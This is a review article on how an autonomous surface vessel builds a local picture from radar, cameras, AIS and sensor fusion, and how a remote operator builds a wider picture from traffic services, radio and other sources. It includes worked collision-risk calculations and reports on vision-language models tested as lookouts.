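# Local and global situational awareness in human-machine teams: what an autonomous vessel senses and what its operator knows

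## What local and global situational awareness mean

Situational awareness (SA) in a changing situation means perceiving the surroundings, understanding how they affect the task, and projecting what will happen next. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, developed the idea for human decision-makers in settings such as aviation and road traffic. On an uncrewed or highly automated vessel, SA is divided between the onboard software and the person who supervises the vessel from elsewhere. The software builds a local picture, or local SA, from the vessel's own sensors, its charts and the signals it receives. The supervisor has a wider picture, or global SA, which draws on the vessel's feed as well as traffic services, weather reports, radio and knowledge of the mission, but doesn't include everything in the local picture.

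Suppose an uncrewed survey vessel is heading north up a harbour approach at dusk. Its camera detects a small wooden boat dead ahead. The boat is unlit and does not transmit on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, so it does not appear on the operator's chart display. A ferry is coming the other way and, on its present course, will pass down the vessel's port side. But the vessel traffic service (VTS), the shore station that monitors and advises shipping in the area, has just told the operator that the ferry will soon turn across the vessel's bow towards a pier on the eastern shore. The vessel's sensors cannot detect this turn until it begins.

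Without the operator's input, the software steers to starboard around the boat and into the path the ferry is about to take. An operator with only the VTS message keeps the vessel on its course because the ferry will cross well ahead, and the vessel hits the boat. Slowing down would deal with both hazards, but seeing why that is the right choice requires knowing about both the boat and the ferry.

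### The ship, the centre and the operator

The survey vessel is a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), which can operate to some degree without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees: a ship with some automated processes and seafarers on board to control it; a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board; a remotely controlled ship with nobody on board; and a ship whose operating system makes decisions and acts by itself. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *What factors may influence decision-making*, reviewed research on human-machine teams with remotely controlled, uncrewed ships in mind. They expect a person to keep monitoring even very highly automated ships, as a backup for whatever the automation cannot handle. That person works in a Remote Operations Centre (ROC), which older papers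 call a shore control centre or remote control centre. The centre can be ashore or on a host ship.

The operator's role ranges from direct control, commanding the ship's movements, to supervision, watching the automation run the ship and being ready to step in. In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization published a vocabulary that marks four points on that range: direct control, tactical control, strategic control and monitoring. Human-factors researchers worry about monitoring because people are bad at watching a system that mostly works. According to Lynch and colleagues, an operator on a long, quiet passage drifts "out of the loop" and needs time to get back in.

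The automation also has limits. Its operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry, is the set of conditions its designers built it for. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, use an ordinary autopilot to show why these conditions matter. An operator can trust the autopilot to sail the ship alone when there is nothing ahead for some time, but must watch it constantly among obstacles, even though it is doing the same job. They conclude that autonomy is either present or absent under given conditions, with no degrees in between, and that either the automation or the operator is in control at any moment, never both.

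The operator may know something important that the vessel has not sensed, even when the automation is properly in control. The survey vessel may be well inside its operational design domain (ODD), in adequate visibility and charted water, while only the operator knows the one fact that matters about the ferry.

### Three levels of awareness

Most work on SA starts from a model by Mica Endsley. In an early paper on teleoperation, she described SA as a current mental model of the environment and expected it to matter particularly for teleoperators, because they are far from the situation they need to be aware of. Her model has three levels, and the harbour case looks different at each.

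Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements. The vessel's camera and image-processing software detect an object and give its bearing and perhaps a rough range. They also register the ferry from its AIS signal and its appearance. The operator sees the ferry on a screen and hears the VTS message but does not perceive the boat.

Comprehension, level 2, means relating those elements to the goal. Lynch and colleagues give the example of an operator who realises that the ship may be on a collision course. The vessel's software instead uses the tracks of two ships to calculate the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the smallest distance there will be between them, and the time until they reach it (TCPA). It then compares both with limits set by its designers. The boat falls inside these limits, so the software counts it as a hazard, but the ferry falls outside them. The operator, however,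 would watch the ferry, because it will cross the vessel's path if it turns for its pier.

At level 3, projection, the two pictures give different forecasts for the same ferry. A simple tracker assumes the ferry will hold its present course and speed, which is a good forecast until the ferry turns. The operator's forecast includes the turn but leaves out the boat, so it gets the survey vessel's own next few minutes wrong.

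Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* that the higher levels of situational awareness also direct the lower ones. An operator who expects a turn looks for the first sign of it, whereas a tracker that has classified the ferry as harmless will not monitor it more closely unless its designers programmed it to.

Remote supervision strains the operator's awareness at two of these levels, the first through distance and the second through automation. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), which describes a hazard-detection module for vessels and its operator display, notes that remote operation changes what the operator sees, hears and feels, which may in turn affect comprehension and projection. Lynch and colleagues cite work by Endsley and Kiris in which people lacked level 2 SA once a machine had taken over the high-level cognitive tasks. They also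 cite the opposite tendency, that automation can lower workload and so help an operator keep SA high. Which effect is stronger depends on the task and on which function is automated.

### What the two must hold in common

A vessel and its operator make a small team, and researchers disagree about what awareness in a team consists of.

In Endsley's account, a team has good SA when each member has the information their own responsibilities require. The vessel and the operator don't need the same information, but whichever of them is responsible for avoiding collisions needs everything relevant to collisions. The survey vessel doesn't meet this requirement, because its software is responsible for avoiding collisions but has no information about the ferry's turn.

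Shared SA is the part of those needs that overlaps. Gao and colleagues, summarising Endsley and Jones, write that good shared SA depends on establishing which information both members need, a device or medium to carry it, mental models similar enough for both to use it, and working routines such as a clear division of tasks. The overlap should stay small. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) proposes that team members pass on only what is relevant, so that nobody is overloaded with information, and notes that choosing what to pass on takes some awareness of what the other members intend. In the harbour, the boat and the ferry's turn both belong in the overlap because each changes what the vessel should do in the next few minutes, but the client's deadline for the survey probably does not.

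A more demanding version of shared awareness also requires a common interpretation. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, use team SA and shared SA interchangeably. They argue that sharing awareness takes more than sharing information, because two agents can receive the same information and sort it into different categories. This can happen even when the wooden boat appears on both displays. The software may classify it as a small, slow obstacle, while an experienced mariner sees someone hauling a net and expects them to start the engine and move off when the net is in.

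In 2006, Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed a different model, distributed SA, which treats awareness as a property of the whole system, spread across its people and devices. According to Stanton (2023), each agent, human or not, has its own unique view, and these views must be compatible for the system to work well. Exchanges between agents, which he calls transactions, maintain the system's awareness, and one agent may compensate when another's awareness degrades. The model was controversial at first, as Salmon and Plant (2022) acknowledge in *Distributed situation awareness*. Part of the dispute is over shared SA, which the theory rejects outright. Reading notes on the theory, titled *distributed situational awareness*, record the objection that agents have different goals and tasks, so the idea of one shared awareness is "misguided".

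In Stanton's view, the only thing the two parties need in common is the ability to use what the other sends. Gao and colleagues describe usable information as information that neighbouring team members can "decode". In the harbour case, the vessel may lack this ability. The VTS message arrives as speech, and if the vessel's software takes no spoken input, it cannot use the message until the operator turns the message into something it can process, such as a closed area on the chart or a new speed.

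Of the three accounts, distributed SA best describes a vessel and its operator. It treats the machine as having awareness and allows for differences between what a camera tracker and a mariner perceive. However, compatibility is hard to check in advance, because a mismatch between their two pictures of the harbour may not show until somebody has to steer. A designer deciding what to put on the operator's screen still has to ask which facts both sides need, as the shared SA account does.

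### Whether a machine comprehends or only represents

People already commonly speak of machines as having situational awareness. The Australian Army Research Centre writes that robotic and autonomous systems must have it to support military operations effectively. Rødseth and Wennersberg require automation to have enough situational awareness to alert the operator in good time.

Engineers can mean something quite modest by situational awareness (SA). *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments* (2026), on two mobile robots that work in the same space, represents SA as a set of variables: each robot's position and posture, its load, the state of its arm, the obstacles, who occupies the shared zones, and any conflict that the software predicts. The paper also gives a good short argument for calling this comprehension. A robot approaching an intersection may be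 safe when it is alone but unsafe when another robot is approaching the same zone, even if its own position and speed are the same. Software that treats the two cases differently has related a fact to its context and its goal, as level 2 requires. Gao and colleagues argue that models that reserve SA for people reduce the machine to one more external factor for the human to be aware of, whereas a machine teammate needs its own SA to coordinate and adapt. They concede that machine SA differs from human SA, notably in its lack of social interaction.

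Humr and colleagues argue that autonomous systems cannot generate shared situational awareness with people, for three reasons. The systems lack requisite variety, a cybernetics term for having responses as varied as the situations that may arise. They cannot reason counterfactually, about what would have happened if things had been different. They also have no algedonic feedback loop, which would signal that an outcome matters, much as pain or pleasure does.

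This argument is conceptual, with no experimental support, and some parts are stronger than others. The point about counterfactuals is too broad. A collision-avoidance routine that compares ten possible courses by the CPA each would produce is already calculating what would happen if the vessel acted differently, though only for the options and categories its designers supplied. The point about variety is stronger, because the sea regularly produces objects and behaviour that nobody listed. The point about the missing pain signal is right that a CPA limit does not register the person in the wooden boat, but whether comprehension requires this is a philosophical question that sea trials will not settle.

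A definition can also determine in advance whether a vessel can have SA. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines human SA as the operator's conscious knowledge. No vessel would meet that definition, but it covers only the human half of the team. For the vessel, "represent" is a safer verb because it doesn't imply that the machine understands. It also leaves the operator with a question that can be answered: under which conditions does the vessel's representation lead to the action that understanding would have led to, and under which does it not?

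### Where the labels "local" and "global" come from

The closest established use of the pair comes from aviation, though it applies to a single pilot rather than a team. Wickens and Prevett (1995), in *Exploring the Dimensions of Egocentricity in Aircraft Navigation Displays*, tested a model in which pilots need both local guidance and global awareness. A more egocentric display, which shows the scene in perspective from near the pilot's viewpoint and rotates the map with the aircraft, supports local guidance better, while a less egocentric one, such as a fixed map from above, supports global awareness.

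Other writers use the terms differently. Gao and colleagues mention a framework for road vehicles in which each vehicle has its own SA and several vehicles pool their sensors to provide "global SA". The vehicles hold both kinds, and no operator is involved. Frequentis' *Situational Awareness USA*, a vendor's page for defence customers, uses "local" for immediate tactical needs and "global" for coordination towards strategic goals. None of these assigns local SA to a vessel and global SA to its operator, and no standard definition appears to do so. The labels are descriptive, and the established term for awareness spread across people and machines in this way is distributed SA.

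Three similar terms should not be confused with local and global situational awareness. Global path planning lays out a whole route from a chart, and local path planning adjusts it around obstacles as they appear. Global Maritime Situational Awareness is a United States government programme that combines data from many agencies and countries to track shipping worldwide. "Situational awareness" in language models means a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it.

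The term "global" is also too strong, because the operator's picture is wider than the vessel's but not necessarily complete or more accurate. Lynch (2025) points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that MASS operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and so depend more on the technology. In one study of a shore control centre that Lynch and colleagues review, the participants had no physical means of verifying the data in front of them, although they all had a maritime background.

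## How an autonomous vessel builds a picture from its own sensors

An autonomous vessel builds its local picture in a chain of processing steps. Sensors take measurements, and software then detects objects, tracks each one over time, merges data on it from several sensors, labels it and extrapolates its movement to judge the risk of collision. Each step has only the output of the previous one, so a boat lost at an early step is missing from all later ones. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shipborne chain and measures how well several of its steps work, using data from a voyage through the channels and anchorages around Zhoushan in eastern China.

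### The sensors

Radar sends out radio pulses from a rotating antenna. The delay of an echo gives the range of the object, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. This works in the dark and in fog, and the other vessel does not have to cooperate, but radar can't detect anything below its horizon. With the antenna at height h1 and the top of the target at height h2, both in metres, the horizon lies at about

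2.2(√h1 + √h2) nautical miles.

The atmosphere bends the waves slightly around the curve of the Earth. If they travelled in straight lines, the factor would be 1.9. A small uncrewed vessel with its antenna 4 m above the water can detect a target 1 m high at 6.6 miles at best, compared with just over 14 miles for a large ship with its antenna at 30 m.

Actual detection ranges are often much shorter. Waves return echoes, known as sea clutter, and a low wooden boat reflects so little that it may stand out only when it is close, or not at all. Radar also measures bearing less precisely than range. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews ship sensors and gives X-band radar, the sharper of the two common types, a range resolution of 1 to 15 m and a bearing resolution of half a degree to one degree. One degree at six miles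 is nearly 200 m, so two boats side by side may return a single echo. S-band radar has a longer wavelength and works better in bad weather, but has worse resolution.

Cameras supply the appearance that radar lacks, though small objects soon become too small to make out. The NavEYE camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a field of view of 63 degrees, so a 5 m boat seen side-on at one mile covers about four pixels. Haze makes this worse in a way that a simple formula describes:

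g = f·t + A(1 − t)

Here g is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, f is the brightness it would record in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, and t is the fraction of light that gets through the haze. As t approaches zero, every pixel approaches A and the boat fades out of the image. Thermal cameras record emitted heat and work at night, but they typically have only 640 by 512 pixels, and heavy rain or a warm background reduces contrast.

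Lidar uses laser pulses to measure distance to within about 2 cm. Its useful range in cars is only 100 to 200 m. A vessel at 8 knots covers that distance in less than 50 seconds, so lidar helps more with docking than with traffic.

AIS gives another ship's position to within about 10 m, at ranges where a camera shows very little. But updates can be infrequent, and the system depends entirely on what the other ship broadcasts. The unlit wooden boat in the harbour approach has no transmitter, other crews sometimes switch theirs off, and some broadcasts are false.

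The vessel also has to know its own position and heading. Radar and cameras measure everything relative to the hull, and the software uses satellite positioning and a gyrocompass to place the results on the chart. A heading error of one degree shifts the plotted position of a ship three miles away by almost 100 m. Liu, Song and colleagues mention trials with a converted cruise boat in South Korea's Pohang Canal, where satellite positioning degraded under steel bridges. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, add sound detectors, weather instruments and underwater sensors to the list of equipment. Sound detectors matter because the international collision rules require a lookout by hearing as well as by sight.

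### Detection

A detector turns raw measurements into a list of objects. For radar, the usual method compares the echo from each small patch of sea with the average of the patches around it, and reports an object where the echo is stronger by a set margin. Lowering the margin picks up weaker echoes, such as those from a wooden boat, but also reports more waves as objects. The best margin depends on the sea state, and in rough water any margin produces some false detections and some missed objects.

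A neural network detects ships in camera images by drawing a box around each one. Liu, Liang and colleagues started with a small general-purpose network already trained on everyday photographs. It scored 58% on their shipboard images, on a measure that counts a box as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box is at least half of the area the two cover together. After further training on about 100,000 ship images, the same network scored 91%. Using full-resolution images raised the score to 94%, because shrinking an image wipes out small and distant ships. On a measure that also demands tighter overlap, the best score was 63%. The network therefore finds most ships but places many of its boxes loosely, which matters because a later step estimates distance from the lower edge of the box.

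These figures come from a single voyage. Most public collections of maritime images show clear weather, as Liu, Song and colleagues point out, so performance in fog is probably much worse.

The training images had only one category, "ship", so the network has no category for a swimmer or a floating container. Other software avoids this problem by marking each pixel as water or not water and treating everything that isn't water as an obstacle. It needs no list of object types, but it can't distinguish a swimmer from a buoy.

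### Matching and fusion

One detection gives a position but normally no course or speed. To get these, tracking software predicts where each known object will be at the next measurement, looks for a detection near that point and uses it to correct the object's track. Two ships that pass close together can swap tracks, and a small boat that disappears behind the waves for several sweeps can lose its track.

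The software must also work out which radar track and which AIS broadcast come from the same ship. The NavEYE method takes the differences between them in latitude, longitude, speed and course, divides each by the error its designers expect (σ), and combines the results into one distance:

D = √[(Δlat/σlat)² + (Δlon/σlon)² + (Δspeed/σspeed)² + (Δcourse/σcourse)²]

It discards pairs with D above 3 and, from the rest, chooses the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Under the published settings, a broadcast and a track can be nine-tenths of a mile apart in latitude and still pass, but a course difference of more than 9 degrees rules a pair out even if the positions coincide. The radar course for the team's reference ferry was wrong by 11.6 degrees on average, so the course limit may explain some of the matches the method misses. It could also break a correct match when a ship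 turns, because a radar tracker takes several sweeps to settle on a new course.

Over the whole voyage, the method found 80% of the true pairs, and 83% of the pairs it declared were correct. An older statistical method, joint probabilistic data association, found slightly more of the true pairs (84%), but only 58% of its declared pairs were correct. A wrong pair attaches one ship's name and course to another ship's echo, and a missed pair can make one ship appear as two objects on the chart.

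Matching camera boxes to these tracks is harder because an image contains no direct measurement of distance. The horizontal position of a box gives a bearing, which fails when several ships lie in nearly the same direction. Liu, Liang and colleagues therefore added a rough distance from the height of the box in the image, since closer ships appear lower down. The gain was largest in crowded water:

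| Measure | Open water | Narrow channel | Port or anchorage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared AIS–radar pairs that were correct | 84.6% | 83.6% | 82.0% |
| True AIS–radar pairs found | 83.4% | 86.9% | 74.6% |
| Camera boxes matched to the right track, bearing only | 75.6% | 12.6% | 18.2% |
| Camera boxes matched to the right track, bearing and distance | 96.5% | 74.9% | 80.4% |

Even the better method fails for a quarter of the ships in a narrow channel. An object's vertical position in the image is also a weak cue to its distance at long range. From a camera 12.5 m above the water, as on this voyage, objects at one mile and two miles appear only about five pixels apart vertically, while a one-degree pitch of the hull moves the whole image by nearly thirty pixels.

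After matching comes fusion, which averages the sources and gives more weight to the more accurate one. If σ² stands for the error variance of each source, the weight of AIS is

σ²radar / (σ²radar + σ²AIS)

and radar gets the remainder. Radar's position error grows with distance because the beam widens, so AIS should count for more when a ship is far away. Compared with a GPS logger on the reference ferry, the fused position had an error 20% lower than AIS alone and 68% lower than radar alone. That is a result for one ship on a regular route. There is also a puzzle in the published constants. Liu, Liang and colleagues write that the result relies more on radar at close range, but their printed variances would give AIS more than 99.9% of the weight at every distance. The fused position would then be practically the AIS position, which the reported errors contradict, so the printed values are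 probably not the ones they used.

Fusion is most fragile when a source drops out. In a simulated loss of AIS, switching directly to radar made the ship's estimated position jump by 210 m. Such a jump can look like a burst of speed or a sudden turn, and it distorts any collision calculation that uses the position. The NavEYE software instead extrapolates the earlier fused track and gradually shifts from that estimate to the remaining sensor's data, which cut the jump to 23 m. During this transition, the displayed track partly relies on the assumption that the ship has kept going as before.

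### Classification

An autonomous vessel must also identify what kind of vessel each object is, because its duties under the collision rules depend partly on vessel type. For example, a power-driven vessel must normally keep clear of one that is fishing or under sail. Classification software uses the camera image, and the AIS ship type if available, to give each object a label, often with a confidence score.

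A network can usually choose only from the categories in its training data, and maritime datasets have between one and about a dozen. It gives an unfamiliar craft the nearest label or none. What a vessel is doing can matter more than its type, but the official signals that show this are small. By day, for example, a fishing vessel displays two black cones with their points together. On a full-size vessel each cone is at least 0.6 m wide, and at one mile that minimum width spans about half a pixel in the NavEYE camera.

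### Projection and collision risk

At this point the software has a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels, and needs to project them forward, the third of Endsley's levels. The standard calculation assumes that both vessels hold their course and speed. Let r be the other ship's position relative to the vessel, and v its velocity relative to the vessel. Then

TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

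For example, an uncrewed vessel might be heading north at 8 knots while a ferry 3 miles due east of it heads west at 16 knots. With east first and north second, the ferry's relative position is r = (3, 0) and its relative velocity is v = (−16, 0) − (0, 8) = (−16, −8). This gives r·v = −48 and |v|² = 320, so TCPA is 48/320 = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes. The ferry will then be at (0.6, −1.2) relative to the vessel, so the CPA is 1.34 miles. It will later cross 1.5 miles astern of the vessel.

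Now suppose the ferry turns north-west after three minutes, and only people on shore know in advance that it will. At the turn, r = (2.2, −0.4) and v becomes (−11.3, 3.3). The CPA falls to 0.23 miles, about 430 m, and the ferry crosses ahead of the vessel instead of astern. Until the turn, the software calculates a CPA of 1.34 miles, which is correct given everything its sensors have measured.

The new closest point is still 11 minutes away, which is plenty of time once the tracker has registered the turn. In a harbour approach with the same speeds and a tenth of the distances, it would be about one minute away.

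Ordinary measurement errors can also determine whether an alarm goes off. If the tracker has the ferry's original course wrong by 10 degrees, the calculated CPA is 0.94 or 1.69 miles, depending on the direction of the error. With an alarm limit of one mile, only the 0.94-mile result sets off the alarm.

More elaborate predictors learn from past AIS tracks. Liu, Song and colleagues describe networks that forecast a range of possible positions instead of a single line, others that estimate a ship's destination, and others that model how ships react to each other. A model trained on enough of this ferry's past tracks could learn that the ferry usually turns for its pier. That would help a great deal on a normal day, but the model would give only a probability, while the traffic service has a definite report about this crossing.

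Under the collision rules, when two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way. A vessel that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam is overtaking and must keep clear. When the ferry turns, it bears about 100 degrees from the uncrewed vessel's bow, or about 10 degrees behind its beam, so this is a crossing and the uncrewed vessel must give way. If the ferry turned a little over two minutes later, it would, on geometry alone, be overtaking and would have to keep clear instead.

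These rules for crossing and overtaking apply only to vessels in sight of one another. A separate rule covers ships that detect each other by radar alone in fog, and it gives neither the right of way. The vessel's correct action can therefore depend on whether the ferry shows up in an image or only as a radar echo.

One common type of planner simulates a fixed set of course and speed changes, then scores each for collision risk, breaches of the rules and the effort of the manoeuvre. Angles and distances are easy to include in the score, but the rules also require action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and programmers have to replace those words with numbers. Liu, Song and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem, particularly when several vessels meet at once or observations are incomplete.

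### What the sensors do not supply

Radar and cameras cannot measure the ferry's intention to turn. They can detect early signs of the turn, such as a slight change of heading, and software can make an informed guess from those. Software that takes no spoken input misses the traffic service's message about the ferry, and it would also miss a radio agreement between two masters to pass starboard to starboard. Local custom appears in sensor data only as statistical patterns, if at all. Past tracks might show that small craft in a certain harbour keep out of the ferry lane, but not whether they do so because of a rule, courtesy or a sandbank.

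Unusual scenes are the hardest to cover because nobody can list them in advance. *Foundation models on the bridge* gives the example of a flag that marks divers in the water. A conventional chain treats the buoy carrying the flag as a small fixed obstacle that the vessel can pass at a modest distance. Somebody who recognises the flag stays well away, because the divers are under the surface, where sensors above the waterline cannot detect them.

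### Vision-language models as a lookout

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. Developers train these models on very large collections of images and text from the internet, so a model may recognise a diver's flag even if no maritime training set contains one. *Foundation models on the bridge* tests whether this broad training is enough for a model to choose a cautious manoeuvre while the vessel waits for its operator.

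The software takes one image from a forward-facing camera and marks the water in it. It then draws and numbers up to 15 short, straight paths on the image, all on the water and at least 40 pixels from anything that isn't water. The model has to describe the hazard, its implications and a sensible action in at most 15 words each. It also has to pick a numbered path or hold position, and no other manoeuvre is allowed.

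The researchers tried this on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but an image generator added the fires and signs. A second language model graded the descriptions against human-written answers, with half of the score for the hazard and a quarter each for the implications and the action. The best model, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.87 out of 1 and took 59 seconds per image. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. The grader was also a version of GPT-5, which could have biased the scores, although it did not know which company's model had written each answer.

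The most important failures don't show up in average scores. Of the descriptions of diver's flags, 64% were in the lowest-scoring quarter of all descriptions, compared with 1% of the descriptions of fires. Models often mistook the flag, or a distant person in the water, for a buoy or clutter. Some still advised slowing down and keeping clear, which reads well even though the model missed the hazard.

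Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the paths for each image. The best model, using a majority vote over three attempts, picked a path they found acceptable in 68% of scenes. Always holding position would have scored 45%, and always taking the path furthest to starboard would have scored 50%. With only 40 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (52 to 80% for the model and 35 to 65% for the starboard rule), so the model's advantage is likely but not certain. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 m further from the fire after one minute at one knot, while keeping course took it 4.3 m closer.

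The team also ran the system five times on a 5 m research vessel in a sheltered harbour. It worked, but the model took about 30 seconds to produce an output. At the trial's speed of one knot, the vessel covers about 15 m in that time, and at 8 knots it would cover more than 120 m.

A person started the alert by hand in those runs. The researchers tested automatic alerts separately, using software in which a model writes a one-sentence description of each image. The software then measures how far that description is from those of 1,000 ordinary scenes. It flagged all ten artificial anomalies and about 4% of 100 ordinary images. Because it checks an image every one or two seconds, that would mean a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds if errors on successive images were independent. They are not, so the real rate should be lower, but only long runs at sea could establish it.

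The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may recognise more, but they would still miss a hazard outside the camera's view. The study did not include tests at night or in rain or glare.

Work from 2026 broadens the tests but does not yet settle these doubts. *WaterVideoQA* (2026) moves from single images to video, with 3,029 clips and 3,673 question-and-answer pairs about waterways. It also introduces NaviMind, a system of cooperating software agents that looks up the relevant maritime regulations and checks its answers against the video. Answering questions about a clip is still some way from using video to steer a vessel. Liu, Song and colleagues review this line of research and find that most of the methods have been tested only in clear weather or simulated scenes. They add that current models reason poorly about space and geometry, tend to invent details when the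 image is ambiguous, and rarely indicate how uncertain they are. They propose checking any safety-critical suggestion from such a model against rule-based risk calculations before the vessel acts on it.

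## How a remote operator builds a wider picture

A remote operator combines data from the vessel with information from elsewhere. Video, radar, object tracks and engine data all travel over the vessel's data link, so the operator loses them together if the link fails. Traffic reports, forecasts and the mission plan arrive by other routes and remain available during a link failure. The operator can also use them to spot errors in the vessel's data.

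### The operator's sources

| Source | Route | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | Through the vessel | Appearance of nearby objects, horns | Delay, limited field of view |
| Radar and object tracks | Through the vessel | Movement of other craft, CPA and TCPA | Carries over the vessel's detection errors |
| Position, heading and depth | Through the vessel | Where the vessel is on the chart | Satellite positioning can fail |
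| Health data | Through the vessel | State of engines, steering, power and sensors | Covers only what the designers chose to measure |
| VTS | Separate | Reported plans, traffic in the area | Often leaves out small craft |
| Shore AIS | Separate | Ships beyond the vessel's own range | Only ships that broadcast |
| Forecasts and tide tables | Separate | Wind, waves and currents to come | Describe an area, not the water at the hull |
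| Official notices | Separate | Temporary closures and restrictions | Somebody has to read and apply them |
| Radio and telephone | Either | What other crews intend | Somebody has to answer |
| Mission plan and support team | Separate | Purpose, priorities, acceptable delay | May be out of date |

Information from the vessel and information from shore are not always independent. A shore Automatic Identification System (AIS) receiver picks up the same broadcasts as the vessel's own, so a ship that transmits a false position will appear in the wrong place on both. Ships talk to each other by very high frequency (VHF) radio, which reaches little further than the horizon. An operator far inland therefore has to speak through a coast station or the vessel's own radio. If the link to the vessel fails, the operator can use only the coast station.

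Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, give examples of what the separate sources are for. They interviewed nine people in China who build or use small uncrewed vessels, and watched three field operations. One interviewee said that the authorities may suddenly close a channel, forcing the operator to reroute the vessel at once. Another said that river banks move by 15 to 20 m between the flood and dry seasons, while most electronic maps use data from a single season. Fishing nets and temporary closures are also often missing from the maps. For this reason, two engineers who work on city rivers follow their vessels in kayaks.

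Radio also lets the operator change what another ship does. According to one interviewee, the operator of an uncrewed vessel made a VHF call in 2023 that woke a man asleep at the helm of a cargo ship near the Yangtze estuary.

### What the operator loses ashore

Mariners call their feel for a vessel "ship sense". *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) traces it partly to the rolling, pitching and slamming of the hull and to how the ship responds to changes in steering or speed. On board, a mariner feels these motions without having to look at anything, and combines them with the view outside and the instruments. An operator ashore can get all of this only as numbers and images on several screens, and has to look at the right one.

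If a net wraps around the propeller, a crew on board would probably feel the shudder and hear the engine labour. An operator ashore may see only that the vessel is moving more slowly than commanded, which a strong current could also cause.

Peng and colleagues report that experienced operators listen to the engine and to turbulence in the water, and watch for ripples that reveal a submerged log. Onboard sensors usually filter out these signals as noise. A microphone on deck would help a remote operator hear horns and engines, but wind and spray can drown them out.

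Screens also take away most of the operator's peripheral vision. From 70 cm away, a monitor 60 cm wide fills about 46 degrees of the view, while human eyes take in around 200 degrees. Fitting a 180-degree panorama onto that monitor shrinks everything to about a quarter of its natural size. Spreading it over several monitors avoids this but divides the operator's attention. One engineer Peng interviewed had the impression that beginners with 180-degree cameras tend to look at less than 100 degrees ahead, and said that "they see everything but comprehend nothing".

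Video delay adds to the problem when the operator steers by hand. At 8 knots a vessel moves about 4 m every second, so if the video is half a second old, the operator has to steer as if the vessel were about 2 m ahead of where it appears.

Drills on MF Estelle, an automated ferry that crosses a canal in Stockholm, show how these losses affect an emergency rescue. For *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025) asked three mariners to rescue a life vest that stood in for a person in the water. In two drills, one mariner steered the ferry and carried out the rescue while somebody playing a passenger pointed at the vest. In a third, one mariner steered as the remote operator, using only screens, while another prepared the rescue equipment on deck. The two talked by phone.

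The remote operator struggled to find the vest on the video from the ferry's four cameras. The lidar didn't detect the vest, although the mariners said it picks up birds and canoeists. The deckhand soon began calling out the vest's bearing and distance, which was not part of the procedure, and the operator steered by those calls. The deckhand sometimes lost sight of the vest while busy with the equipment, which caused delays.

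Having a second person to steer helped because the deckhand could stay at the rescue gate. The mariners who worked alone had to walk there from the bridge, and by the time they arrived the vest had drifted away. They rated this approach as the hardest part of the rescue.

The remote operator's station was on the ferry's own bridge with the outside view blocked, so the operator could feel the hull move and the thrusters vibrate, which would be impossible ashore. The drills also took place in daylight and mild weather, though the mariners thought a real person would be easier to spot than a life vest. One remote drill is little evidence of how often such a rescue would succeed, but it shows that the cameras left a gap that somebody on deck had to fill.

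Some operators avoid the problem by staying close to the vessel. The people Peng and colleagues interviewed often preferred what the paper calls a "shore-based perspective", in which the operator stands on the bank with a handheld controller, rather than working from a ROC, and watches the vessel directly. From there, the operator can see the current, hear other boats and react with little delay, which is particularly useful for docking.

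This view also has limits. The controllers have a range of 1 to 2 km, but one engineer said that on rivers wider than 200 m operators often can't tell the bow from the stern. When the vessel comes towards them, left and right on the controller are reversed from their viewpoint. Even a single vessel nearby can be demanding to operate. During a search for hidden pipes that the researchers watched, the operator had to hold the vessel 2 m from the bank while reading sonar images and walking along a slope.

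The nine interviewees work on inland and coastal waters, and much of the evidence comes from their own accounts. Their preference is reasonable for a small boat on a river but impossible to meet for a ship beyond the horizon.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An uncrewed ship on a long passage may need nothing from its operator for hours. The European project MUNIN studied an uncrewed bulk carrier that would cross oceans mostly by itself. In a simulation, Man and colleagues tested a prototype of its shore centre with four master mariners and a ship engineer.

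Each operator had a workstation for six ships, with a chart, a weather display, a display for steering and speed, and one dashboard per ship. A dashboard had nine panels, each with a green, yellow or red flag. Yellow meant that something needed attention, and red meant that it needed immediate action. The operator could ask a supervisor to call in an engineer or a captain, and the captain was supposed to make the final decision.

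The group worked through five scenarios in two days. Two involved engine trouble, one involved another ship breaking the collision rules, and one involved the automatic weather routing failing in a storm. In the remaining scenario, the captain had to steer through a channel to an anchorage and hand the ship to a crew.

Some alarms came late, and others did not appear when they should have. One operator, busy with several tasks, missed an alarm that did appear. A participant said that without a sound "we probably would miss it". When operators noticed a problem, they found it hard to judge how serious it was. They asked for onboard video and sound to check what the dashboard showed.

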